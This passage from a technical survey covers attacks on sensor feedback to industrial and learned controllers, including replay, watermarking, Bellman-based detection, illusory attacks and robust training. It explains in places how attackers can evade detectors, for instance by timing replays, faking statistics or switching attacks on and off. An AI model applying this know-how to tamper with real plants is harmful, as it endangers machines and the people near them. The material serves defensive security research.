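A replay passes this test because the controller calculates its commands from the replayed readings. It therefore issues the same commands as it did during the recording, and the old readings are the correct response to them. To a good approximation, the residual under replay is

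r ≈ H(u′ − u) + e′

where *u′* is the command at the time of the recording, *u* is the command now, *H* is the effect of a small change in the command on the next reading, and *e′* is the noise in the recording. When *u* equals *u′*, only the old noise remains, and it has the normal size. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, note that replayed readings from a plant in a steady state are statistically correct and can bypass traditional detectors. The switch from live to recorded data may cause a jump, but an attacker can wait until the plant is in a similar state to the one in the recording.

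### A secret signal in the commands

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands, a method now called physical watermarking. At each step, the controller draws a random number φ and sends u + φ to the plant. The detector includes φ in its prediction, so clean residuals stay as small as before. A replayed reading contains the plant's response to an older random number φ′, which almost never matches the new one. The residual becomes

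r ≈ e′ + H(φ′ − φ)

If the random numbers had variance *U′* during the recording and have variance *U* now, the residual's variance rises from σ² to σ² + H²(U′ + U). The table applies this formula to the drone, with the false positive rate still at 0.5 percent per step.

| Typical effect of the watermark on the height | Variance of the residual under replay, compared with normal | Chance of an alarm per step | Average wait for an alarm |
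|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 5 cm | 1.5 times | 2.2% | 46 steps |
| 10 cm | 3 times | 10.5% | 10 steps |
| 20 cm | 9 times | 35% | 3 steps |

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call this active detection, because the defender alters the system to reveal attacks that passive analysis of the data would miss. The drawback is that a drone defended this way constantly bobs up and down slightly.

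Under replay, the residual also contains the current watermark with its sign reversed, so a detector can use the correlation between the two as well as the size of the residual. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) does this by running CUSUM on the residual and the watermark together. A standard approximation gives the average detection delay as the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence between the data under attack and clean data. For the drone with a 10 cm watermark, the divergence is 0.45 for the residual alone and 0.65 for the pair. With one false alarm every 10,000 steps, CUSUM would then need about 20 steps with the residual alone and 14 with the pair. Testing each residual separately would take about 40 steps.

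Some learned policies draw each action at random from their output probabilities. This randomness can serve the same purpose as a watermark if the detector records which action the policy drew. A policy that always takes its most probable action lacks this randomness and needs an added signal.

Watermarking fails against an attacker who has a model of the plant and can read the current command, including the watermark. Such an attacker can calculate the correct response and send that instead of a recording. Rubio-Hernan et al. (2017) show that the early detector by Mo and colleagues detects only some attacks on data integrity, and describe two kinds of attacker who evade it.

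*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) gives a stronger guarantee when the sensors are malicious but the actuator, which carries out the commands, is honest. The actuator adds the secret signal and tests whether the reported measurements respond to it. A malicious sensor can then stay undetected only if the distortion it adds has zero power, meaning that the squared distortion averages to zero over the long run. Ten false readings in an endless record also meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that lasts only a second.

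### Adjusting the watermark with DynaMark

A strong watermark exposes a replay quickly but makes the machine less accurate and wastes energy. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, treat the choice of strength as an optimisation problem and include a procedure for plants whose parameters are unknown. Such methods typically assume that the plant is linear and use one fixed strength. A machine tool that keeps changing speed and direction may need a stronger watermark at some moments than at others.

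DynaMark trains a policy by reinforcement learning to set the watermark's variance at every step. The policy receives the latest measurement and *d*, the estimated probability that a replay is under way, which Bayes' rule updates after each test. Its reward is

reward = −ω₁|φ| − ω₂ · (deviation from the path without a watermark) + ω₃|0.5 − d|

The first two terms penalise energy use and inaccuracy, and the weights ω set how much each term counts. The last term rewards certainty in either direction, even when mistaken. The reward alone therefore doesn't ensure detection, so the evidence for the method comes from its tests.

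Aftabi and colleagues first tested DynaMark on an emulator of a Siemens machine tool controller. Halfway through each run of 1,200 steps, the attacker began to replay old readings and reversed the commands to the machine. DynaMark raised its first alarm one step after the attack began in all 40 runs, and *d* reached 0.95 within 15 steps.

A constant strong watermark was also quick but used more energy and disturbed the machine more. A constant weak one was slow or unreliable. A simple rule that raised the variance in proportion to *d* had trouble increasing it at first, because the watermark stayed too weak to produce the evidence needed to strengthen it.

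DynaMark may offer only a small gain over a well-chosen constant watermark on this emulator. When Aftabi and colleagues tried many constant strengths, they found a point beyond which a stronger watermark reduced accuracy much more but improved detection only a little, and DynaMark operated near that point. Its main advantage there was that nobody had to find the right constant first. However, the emulator's dynamics are linear, so its watermark needs less adjustment than one on a machine whose behaviour changes.

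The method also worked on a physical stepper motor, where *d* reached 1 within five samples of a replay attack. Aftabi and colleagues had trained the policy on an emulator of the motor. They compared DynaMark with two watermark designs that assume a linear plant, but only on the emulator. One of these designs adjusts its watermark strength online, and that strength settled so low that the design raised almost no alarms.

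All of these tests use conventional controllers rather than learned ones, and the detector needs a plant model to form its residuals. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to controllers that work from camera images. A learned model predicts how a compressed version of the image should change after each command, and a multivariate CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors.

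### Checking a learned controller against its own values

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no plant model, but if it learned a Q-function, false feedback can be inconsistent with the learned values. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) develops a test based on this inconsistency, called Bellman Deviation Detection.

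The test uses the Bellman equation. Under the best policy, the value of action *a* in state *s* equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q\*(s, a) = average of [r + γV\*(s′)]

After every step, the detector computes how far the observed outcome is from the learned value. With hats for the controller's estimates, this temporal-difference error is

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′)

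A single error is weak evidence of a breach, because the plant is partly random and the next state may have been better or worse than average. The detector therefore averages the errors for each state-action pair and discards pairs with too few visits. It declares a breach if the absolute value of any remaining average exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is the largest error in any value of the learned Q-function.

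The threshold follows from the definition of *d*. With an exact Q-function and feedback that has not been tampered with, the average would be zero. An error of up to ε in Q̂ can shift it by up to ε, and an error of up to ε in V̂ can shift it by up to another γε. Without tampering, the average therefore stays within (1 + γ)ε of zero once there are enough visits.

During an attack, the readings come from the attacker's model of the plant. If that model is wrong, the reported next states have the wrong frequencies, and the average shifts by the value drift

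Φ(s, a) = |Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′)) · (r + γV\*(s′))|

where the sum runs over all possible next states, *p* is their true probability and *p̂* the attacker's. In the worst case, the errors in the Q-function cancel up to (1 + γ)ε of this drift, which leaves an average of at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε. The alarm is certain if this still exceeds the threshold:

Φ − (1 + γ)ε > (1 + γ)ε

Let Φmin be the smallest drift of any state-action pair. Detection is then guaranteed, whichever pairs the controller visits, if

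Φmin > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.14 and Φmin must exceed 0.28.

For the hovering drone at nine metres, for example, the true value of climbing is 0. Suppose that after one climb command in five, the attacker's readings show the drone stuck at nine metres, which carries a one-point penalty. The average reported outcome is then −0.2, and the average temporal-difference error is 0.2. With an exact Q-function, the test raises an alarm because 0.2 exceeds 0.14. If the Q-function has errors of up to 0.1, the average temporal-difference error could be as low as 0.06, and the attack could go unnoticed.

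The example also shows that an attack can be detectable when the condition fails, since 0.2 is below 0.28. Rani and Franceschetti call the condition "necessary and sufficient", but they prove only that it is sufficient. The alarm depends on the largest average, so one badly faked pair that the controller visits often can trigger it even if Φmin is zero.

An attacker can dilute the evidence by switching the false feedback on and off. If the attack is active for a share ν of the time, the drift in the average shrinks by the same factor, and the condition becomes

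ν · Φmin > 2(1 + γ)ε

With the same numbers and an attack active a quarter of the time, Φmin must exceed 1.12.

### Who learns faster

The attacker learns the plant by listening to the connection before the attack, and the controller learns its values by training. Both errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data. After *t_b* steps of listening, the attacker's drift is of the order of 1/√t_b. After *t_a* steps of training, the controller's error ε is of the order of 1/√((1 − γ)³ t_a). Substituting both into the condition gives the training the defender needs:

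t_a ∝ t_b · (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

If an attacker listens for twice as long, the defender must train for twice as long. Rani and Franceschetti prove that no detector can do better than linear growth in this setting.

But the factor that depends on γ rises steeply, from about 9 at γ = 0.4 to about 3,600 at γ = 0.9 and almost 4 million at γ = 0.99, a common setting for tasks with distant goals. These figures show how much harder the defender's task becomes when rewards far in the future matter, but they aren't literal multiples of the attacker's listening time, because the formula leaves out constants. They may also overstate the increase, because the derivation treats the attacker's drift as independent of γ. Differences in value between states can grow as γ approaches 1 and make a false model easier to detect.

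Freezing the policy before deployment gives the attacker another advantage, because the attacker can keep listening for months after the controller has stopped learning. An operator could respond by continuing to refine a separate Q-function for the detector while leaving the policy unchanged, but would have to make sure that the new training data were clean.

The same analysis applies to a looped recording. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the loop shows each transition as often as it occurred during the recording. Rani and Franceschetti prove that these frequencies are the best estimate of the plant's transition probabilities for an attacker who learns by listening. Twenty-one seconds of data would give a poor estimate, but several months could give one that the test cannot distinguish from the real plant.

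### An 11-state test and its distance from a real plant

Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a random walk along 11 positions, from −5 to 5. The controller can step left, stay or step right. The walk reaches the intended position 60 percent of the time, lands one position off 30 percent of the time, and two off 10 percent. The reward is 5 in the centre and falls by one per position to 0 at the ends, where the walk stops permanently. The discount factor is 0.4.

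In the first test, the controller trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker listened for 1,000. The largest average stayed below the threshold when there was no attack and settled above it during an attack. The researchers then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts. They report no false positive rate for these trials.

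The small number of states matters because the detector needs a separate average for each state-action pair, and the simulation has only 33 pairs. A plant with ten sensors, each rounded to 100 levels, has 10²⁰ states and would almost never visit the same one twice. Grouping similar states might help, but the current guarantee would no longer apply. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work, so the method does not yet cover most of the learned controllers now used in aircraft and walking robots.

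Averaging also takes time. If single temporal-difference errors have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the random error of their average to 0.02 takes 2,500 visits to the same pair. If all 33 pairs were equally common, this would take 82,500 steps, or 2.3 hours at ten decisions a second. The test could expose someone who slowly wears out a pump, but it would detect an attack on a car far too late.

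A long clean record lengthens the delay. The proof covers attacks that begin after monitoring starts, because any finite clean period eventually becomes negligible in an average over unlimited time. But if the detector has run for 100 clean hours, an attack with a drift of 1.12 must continue for 33 hours before it makes up the quarter of the record that the guarantee requires. Restarting the averages regularly would shorten this wait but leave less data in each average.

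The operator also needs a trustworthy value for ε, but the operator of a real plant has no exact Q-function against which to measure the error. A researcher can calculate one for an 11-state problem. Q-values in that problem cannot exceed 5/(1 − 0.4), or about 8.3, so an ε of 0.1 would limit the error in every estimate to little more than 1 percent of that maximum.

Rani and Franceschetti say that an overestimate of ε is enough and suggest obtaining one with bootstrap methods, which repeat an estimate on resampled data to see how much it varies. But overestimating ε raises the drift needed for guaranteed detection, from 0.28 to 0.84 if the true ε is 0.1 and the operator assumes 0.3. Resampling data from a simulator also can't reveal how the simulator differs from the plant, and further training in the simulator won't remove the error caused by that difference. Even with a correct ε, the plant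 may change as it ages, and a worn valve can then produce the same kind of deviation as an attack.

Finally, the operator can't check whether the guarantee applies, because Φmin depends on the attacker's model. An attacker with a perfect model produces no drift.

### Physical checks written by a language model

The methods so far test whether readings respond correctly over time. Readings from different parts of a plant must also agree. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level must rise, and a pump that is off should have no flow. An attacker who fakes one reading can break one of these relations even when the false value looks normal by itself.

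Engineers usually have to derive these relations by hand for each plant. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to derive them instead. The model receives a description of the plant and proposes relations as formulas. Software then fits constants, such as the size of a tank, to normal data and reports how often each formula raises a false alarm and how strongly it reacts to artificial changes in the readings. The language model then revises its formulas and submits up to 24 of them. The resulting detector is a fixed list of formulas that an engineer can read, and it runs without the language model. It raises an alarm when the worst violation of any formula passes a threshold.

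The researchers tested PIA on BATADAL, a public benchmark with hourly data from a model water network. Its 43 signals include tank levels, pump flows and pressures. On seven test attacks, PIA averaged an F1 of 0.878 over five design sessions, against 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. The improvement came from recall, which was 0.874 for PIA and 0.349 for that detector. Precision was similar, at 0.885 for PIA and 0.904 for the other detector.

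The difference was largest for four attacks that concealed their effects with replayed or shifted readings. PIA's alarm was on for 82 to 99 percent of each attack, while no other detector's alarm was on for more than 36 percent. In one of these attacks, the replayed readings from a pumping station no longer matched live pressures at the station next to it.

PIA largely missed the seventh attack, which altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller while the level reported to the operators stayed in its normal range. PIA's alarm was on for 19 percent of that attack, slightly less than the best other detector's.

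The data have been public for years, so the language model may have seen descriptions of the attacks during training, but one experiment makes this a less likely explanation for the result. When the researchers renamed all the signals and cut the plant description to one sentence, F1 fell only to 0.858. When they restored the description but removed the data and testing tools, F1 dropped by 0.28. Testing formulas against normal data therefore mattered more than knowledge of the plant. Precision would still be far lower in a real plant, where attacks are much rarer than the benchmark's seven in three months.

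The pumps in this network follow fixed switching rules, so the results don't show how well PIA would protect a learned controller. In four of the five sessions, the language model turned the switching rules into checks. A neural network has no short rules to turn into checks, but an operator could run a second copy of the policy on the reported readings and compare its actions with those of the pumps. The checks on tanks and pipes depend on the plant's physics, so they would still apply if the learned controller kept the plant within the range of the normal data.

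None of these checks would expose a replay of all 43 signals at once, because the recorded values satisfied every relation when the plant produced them. The operator can detect such a replay only by adding a random signal to the commands or by using a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

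## Attacks that statistical detectors cannot see

A statistical detector compares the readings it receives with those a clean system would send. It cannot detect an attack, such as a full replay, whose false readings have the same statistics as clean operation.

### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

A detector receives a history, meaning the observations and actions so far, and must decide whether it came from the clean system, which produces each possible history with probability P₀, or the attacked system, which produces it with probability P₁. Any detector amounts to a list of the histories that set off the alarm. The total probability of those histories is the false positive rate *α* under P₀ and the detection rate *d* under P₁.

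These two rates can't be further apart than the two distributions are. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in statistics, expresses this limit through the KL divergence between the distributions:

|d − α| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the divergence is zero, the detection rate *d* equals the false positive rate *α*. A detector that flags 5 percent of clean flights then also flags 5 percent of attacked ones, which is no better than flagging one flight in 20 at random. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*α*, which is 1 in this case, so the odds stay the same.

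The bound applies to any detector that uses only the history, even a neural network with unlimited training data. The curvature test, AD3's action counts and measurements of a policy's activations are all computed from the observations the policy receives. If an attack doesn't change the distribution of those observations, it doesn't change the distribution of anything computed from them either. A detector can do better if it also inspects the policy's weights or has a sensor the attacker can't reach, because both provide information from outside the history.

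Most attacks leave some divergence, which adds up over successive steps. Suppose each step adds 0.0001. After 200 steps, even the best detector's detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. After 5,000 steps, the limit is 50 points. At ten decisions a second, 200 steps take 20 seconds and 5,000 take about eight minutes, so a car could crash long before any detector had good evidence. For a building controller that acts once an hour, 5,000 steps take seven months.

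*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) breaks the comparison of histories into three tests. First, every observation must be one that the clean system could produce, so an altimeter reading of minus 40 metres from the hovering drone fails. Second, every observation must follow the previous one and the latest action with the same probability as in the clean system, so a two-metre jump in one turn fails. Third, once the latest observation is known, older ones must not help to predict the next. Stuxnet's 21-second loop fails this test because its noise repeats.

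A history that passes all three tests is statistically the same as a clean one, though the true states and rewards behind it can be very different. Checking for dependence on older observations can take a lot of data, so an attack may go unnoticed in practice even if the tests could detect it in theory.

### A two-state example

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack that passes these tests a perfect illusory attack. Their simplest example has two states, a rare one with probability 1/3 and a common one with probability 2/3. The controller must choose a different action in each. When it observes the true state, it always chooses correctly, and its expected return is 1.

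An attacker who swaps the two states in every report makes the controller choose wrongly every time, so the return falls to 0. This attack is easy to notice because the rare state appears in two thirds of the reports instead of one third. If successive states are independent, a detector that collects 30 reports and raises the alarm when at least 16 show the rare state would catch 96 percent of these attacks and wrongly flag 2 percent of clean records.

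The undetectable attack always reports the rare state as the common one, but misreports the common state only half the time. The table gives the probability of each combination of true and reported state.

| True state | Reported as rare | Reported as common | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The bottom row matches the clean frequencies, so the divergence is zero and no count of the reports can reveal the attack.

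The controller's return is now 1/6. It still acts correctly in one third of cases, when the attacker truthfully reports the common state. If every correct action earned a reward of 1, the return would be 1/3. A return of 1/6 is consistent with a reward of 2 for the correct action in the rare state, ½ for the correct action in the common state, and 0 for a wrong action.

The attacker therefore has to do less damage to stay hidden. No other undetectable attack does more harm in this example, because the attacker already misreports the rare state every time, and misreporting the common state more often would make "rare" appear too often. If the attacker misreported the common state 60 percent of the time, the return would fall a little further, to 0.13, and the rare state would appear in 40 percent of reports. That attack is detectable, but each report provides only about a twenty-fourth as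 much evidence as under the full swap.

An operator who measured the return would notice the drop from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller has no separate measurement of reward in operation, and add that rewards often come too rarely or too late to help much. Some operators do eventually get such a measurement. For example, a building's electricity bill would show that a battery had been charging at the wrong hours, even if every hourly reading had looked normal.

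### Detection in four simulated tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested illusory attacks on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging up and balancing a pendulum, and making a one-legged and a two-legged robot run. They tried perfect attacks and approximate ones, which keep each new observation close to what the clean system would produce but don't match its statistics exactly. They compared these with two standard attacks, which must stay within a perturbation budget but don't have to produce a believable sequence of observations. Under one of the standard attacks, for example, the cart appears to jump sideways.

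The detector was a dynamics model of the kind described earlier, with a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 3 percent per episode. It used a simplified form of CUSUM that flagged an episode as soon as one prediction error exceeded the threshold, without keeping a running total. This was enough because transitions in these simulated tasks have no randomness, so one impossible transition is conclusive evidence.

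The detector caught the standard attacks almost every time and the approximate illusory attacks very rarely. The table gives the pendulum results at the larger of the two perturbation budgets tested, though the perfect attack has no budget.

| Pendulum | Episodes flagged | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.2% | −189 |
| Standard attack | 97.7% | −1,387 |
| Approximate illusory attack | 4.9% | −1,170 |
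| Perfect illusory attack | 3.6% | −1,205 |

The detector flagged the perfect attack about as often as it flagged clean episodes, as the bound requires. The result also shows that a plausible sequence of reports can hide the attack even when the reported state is far from the true one.

Concealment again reduced the damage. On a scale where 100 is the most damaging result, one standard attack averaged 87 over the four tasks, the approximate illusory attacks 67, and the perfect ones 57. The reduction was smaller for the pendulum, where even the perfect attack caused about 85 percent as much loss of return as the standard one.

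The low detection rate for approximate attacks is partly due to the detector. These attacks leave traces, but the dynamics model was a small network with two layers of ten neurons, and its errors required a higher detection threshold. The simplified CUSUM also ignores small errors that a running total would add up. A better detector might catch many more approximate attacks, but no improvement would help against perfect ones.

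*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found a similar trade-off in a simulated power system, where avoiding detection sharply limited how far an attacker could change the observations. Over a whole time series, the attack still visibly altered the distribution of differences between successive readings. An effective defence would have to recognise the attack from a few readings and would need a very reliable model of clean ones.

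### A study with ten people

People monitor many automated systems, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people notice these attacks. Ten graduate students who didn't know the study's purpose watched clean videos of the cart and the pendulum, then a random mix of clean and attacked videos. For each video in the mix, they marked whether it showed the same system as before. The researchers left out the perfect attacks, which are undetectable by definition.

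The participants recognised the standard attacks with high accuracy. But they judged videos of approximate illusory attacks to be normal almost as often as clean videos, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level.

A study of ten people can show that a large effect exists, such as the suspicion that a jumping cart arouses, but it is too small to show that an effect is absent. If people in general found 10 percent of clean videos and 40 percent of attacked videos suspicious, a study in which ten people each judged one video of each kind would miss the difference more often than not. Even if none of the ten had noticed any attack, as many as 26 percent of similar people might still be able to. Each participant actually judged several videos, which helps somewhat, but answers from the same person are not independent.

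The participants were also beginners watching short clips of simple systems. A technician who has watched the same pump for ten years might notice an approximate attack that the participants missed. Experience does not help a technician who can see only the screen detect a perfect attack, because the bound applies to people as well as programs.

### What the attacker needs

A perfect attack requires far more access than most attackers have. The attacker must rewrite every reading that the detector uses, know which actions the controller takes, and predict how the plant would respond to each one. Even one informative sensor that the attacker cannot alter can make the false history statistically different from a clean one. Franzmeyer and colleagues also gave their attacker the simulator's exact rules for how one state leads to the next, and nobody has such exact rules for a real machine.

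An attacker with an approximate model leaves a trace that depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the sensor noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the attacker's predictions are off by *e*, each step adds

e² / (2σ²)

to the divergence. For an altimeter with σ = 10 centimetres, an error of one centimetre adds 0.005 per step. At ten decisions a second, the bound then allows a 50-point gap between detection rate and false positive rate after ten seconds. With an error of one millimetre, reaching that point takes 17 minutes. To come close to these limits, the defender also needs a model of the clean plant that is accurate to within the attacker's error. The information advantage that Rani and Franceschetti require for guaranteed detection reflects the same contest over who knows the plant better.

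Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some systems allow no perfect attack. In their four tasks, the perfect attacks depend on the symmetry of the starting positions, which are spread evenly around a central point. Many real systems are less symmetric. For example, a drone that always takes off from the same pad leaves the attacker no other believable starting position to report.

An attacker can also exploit symmetry in the way a machine moves. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (Ueda and Kwon, 2024) demonstrates this on a Turtlebot 3, a small two-wheeled robot. The attacker changed both the commands to the robot and the readings from it through its network connection, so the robot drove along the wrong path while the controller received readings that matched the right one. The attacker needed to know the robot's starting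 position and the general form of its equations of motion, but did not need a complete model. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (Ueda and Blevins, 2024) shows the same weakness in a six-jointed FANUC robot arm.

These robots had conventional controllers, but Ueda and Kwon's proof applies to any controller, so a learned policy would be just as vulnerable. They also show that a watermark in the commands would not expose the attack. Encrypting the connection may not be enough, because some encryption schemes let an attacker multiply or shift a number without decrypting it. Ueda and Kwon caution that such attacks always exist for linear plants but not necessarily for nonlinear ones.

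Ueda and Kwon's countermeasure is a signature that the robot calculates from its true position using a secret formula. The controller applies the same formula to the position it receives, and a mismatch reveals the attack. An attacker who intercepts enough positions and signatures can work out the formula. In one test, 150 samples from the robot's ordinary path were too few. In a simulation in which the robot covered most of its workspace, 1,000 samples gave the attacker a close estimate. Ueda and Kwon therefore recommend changing the formula's coefficients before each run. The method also needs a position sensor and a program on the robot that the attacker can't alter.

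### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A detection rate can be misleading when the test includes only attacks that ignore the detector. On the pendulum, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured a detection rate of 97.7 percent for the standard attack but only 4.9 percent for the approximate illusory attack, which an attacker can choose if they know that the detector uses a dynamics model.

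Franzmeyer and colleagues combine damage and detection by counting the damage as zero in every episode that the detector flags. On the pendulum, the standard attack then reduces the controller's return by about 28 points per episode on average (1,198 × 0.023), and the approximate illusory attack reduces it by about 933 (981 × 0.951). An attacker facing a detector is therefore better off with the illusory attack, which does over 30 times as much damage, even though the standard attack does more when there is no detector. The calculation favors the detector because it assumes that every alarm comes in time to prevent all the harm.

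A detector's real detection rate is the rate it achieves against the attack a well-informed opponent would choose. Tests with older attacks can only overestimate that rate, even if the attacks are varied. Guo and Huang found that PolicyGuard worked about equally well for trigger patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. This is weaker evidence than their separate adaptive tests, because changing the patch size doesn't help an attacker avoid the detector.

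Defences that aim to withstand attacks have the same problem. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), older attacks had little effect on one of the strongest defences, but a new attack still caused substantial losses. The new attack's false images also had the lowest reconstruction errors of all the attacks compared. A detector that relies on reconstruction error, such as the autoencoder of Xiong and colleagues, would probably miss this attack more often than those used in earlier tests.

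Designers who attack their own defence can still make mistakes. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined a defence for image classifiers that a leading security conference had accepted. The designers' evaluation code contained a bug. After Carlini changed one line, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent. He adds that figures in the defence paper already contained evidence of a problem with the test. One useful check is to raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace the input completely. If the defence still appears to work, the attack code is probably broken.

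A good adaptive test gives the attacker the detector, its threshold and plenty of computing time, and reports the damage alongside the detection rate. A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker didn't search well enough. The KL bound is more conclusive because it proves that a perfect illusory attack will evade every detector that uses only the history.

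Another approach is to train the detector against an attacker who adapts to it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats detection as a game on a road network. The attacker falsifies the travel times that vehicles use to choose their routes, aiming to make journeys longer. The defender receives the same false times and decides when to raise an alarm. It loses points for every vehicle still on the road and a fixed number of points for each false alarm. The two sides take turns training against a mixture of the other's earlier strategies, so the detector is trained on attacks designed to evade it before it is deployed.

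This prepares the detector only for the kinds of attack found during training. The detector also relies only on travel times that the attacker can alter, so the KL bound still applies. An attacker who reproduces the statistics of normal traffic will evade the detector, but can then delay the vehicles only as much as those statistics allow.

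## Making the policy robust instead of detecting the attack

If a drone still flies acceptably when its altimeter reads half a metre too high, nobody needs to detect that error. Robust training tries to make the policy tolerate every perturbation up to a chosen limit. It doesn't use an alarm, so there are no false alarms or detection delays. But robust policies often perform worse when there is no attack, and they offer no assurance against perturbations above the limit.

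### The worst case as a training goal

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, expressed this aim as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the usual model a set B(s), which contains the false observations that an attacker may report when the true state is *s*. With a perturbation budget ε, B(s) usually contains every observation whose readings all lie within ε of the true ones. The attacker's rule ν replaces *s* with some ν(s) from this set. The policy π acts on ν(s), but the plant continues from the true state. The worst-case value of the policy is

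Ṽ(s) = min over ν of the expected return from *s* when π acts on ν(s)

Robust training looks for a policy that maximizes this value. Zhang and colleagues prove that there isn't always one policy that maximizes it in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward under attack, while a random policy still gets some.

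If an attacker can shift the hovering drone's height reading by up to one metre, a reading of ten can mean a height of nine, ten or eleven. If the policy holds at a reading of ten, the attacker can keep the drone at nine metres by always reporting ten. If the policy climbs instead, the attacker can't keep it there this way, but the drone leaves its target whenever the reading is true. Better training can't resolve this conflict, because the policy can't determine the true height from the current reading alone.

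Earlier readings may contain information that a manipulated reading lacks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an agent on a small grid whose policy was a simple table rather than a neural network. An attacker could repeatedly make the agent step into a trap by reporting its position as one square off. A policy with a small memory almost eliminated the attack's effect.

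### Smoothness penalties and learned attackers

A smoothness penalty trains the policy to act similarly on similar observations. The 2020 paper justifies this with a bound on how much value an attack can remove:

largest loss of value ≤ α · D

Here *D* is the largest total variation distance, over all states and allowed false observations, between the policy's action probabilities on the true and the false observation. This distance runs from 0 to 1. The factor α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward.

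The bound is very loose for tasks with distant goals. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the loss can never exceed 200, but α is about 19,800. The bound is therefore useful only when *D* is below about 1 percent. It is a reason to try the penalty, but it offers little assurance about a trained policy.

The 2021 method trains the policy against an attacker that also learns. When the policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions are the false observations, and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker, even without access to the policy's weights. On a simulated running robot, the strongest earlier attack cut the reward from 7,117 to 489. The learned attacker made the robot run backwards, which reduced the reward to −660.

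Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the policy and training the attacker. The table compares four kinds of policy. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward under six types of attack.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Learned attacker, policy with memory | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
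| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination was the most robust on all four robots. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced normal reward by up to 14 percent, though it slightly raised Hopper's. The penalty alone cut HalfCheetah's normal reward by about half. The quality of the attacker used in training also matters. Hopper policies trained against an older, weaker attack had a worst-case reward of 291, compared with 636 for an ordinary policy.

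The decision rule for alarms also shows when robust training is worthwhile. For HalfCheetah, the combination loses 960 points in a clean episode and gains 5,466 in an attacked one, so it raises average reward if more than about 15 percent of episodes are attacked (960/6,426). The threshold is 7 percent for Ant and 23 percent for Walker2d. Real attacks are probably much rarer, in which case the argument for robust training depends on harm that the reward leaves out, such as a robot falling on someone. A robust policy also performs worse in every clean episode, not just in those where a detector would raise a false alarm.

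None of these training methods guarantees a minimum reward. The second number in each cell is the worst result the researchers could find with hundreds of trained attackers, and a better attacker might do more damage. On Walker2d, for example, the policy with the smoothness penalty kept a reward of 3,668 against the most damaging earlier attack but only 2,908 against the learned attack.

### Certified bounds

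A successful attack gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case can be, and a certificate gives a proven upper bound.

Some certificates cover single actions. Software calculates how far the network's outputs could move for any observation within the budget. If the preferred action still scores highest, no attack within the budget can change the policy's choice. In the 2020 tests on Pong, with a budget of one grey level per pixel, an ordinary policy lost every point under attack. A policy trained with one version of the smoothness penalty kept a perfect score, but the software couldn't certify any of its actions. The policy may be that robust, or the researchers may not have found an attack that works.

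Other certificates cover the return of a whole episode. The usual method is *policy smoothing*, which *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted from randomized smoothing in image classification. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. A small deliberate change is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it has only a limited effect on the probability of any outcome.

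Let *p* be the probability that the policy reaches a given return in clean operation with the noise switched on. Under attack, that probability is at least

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

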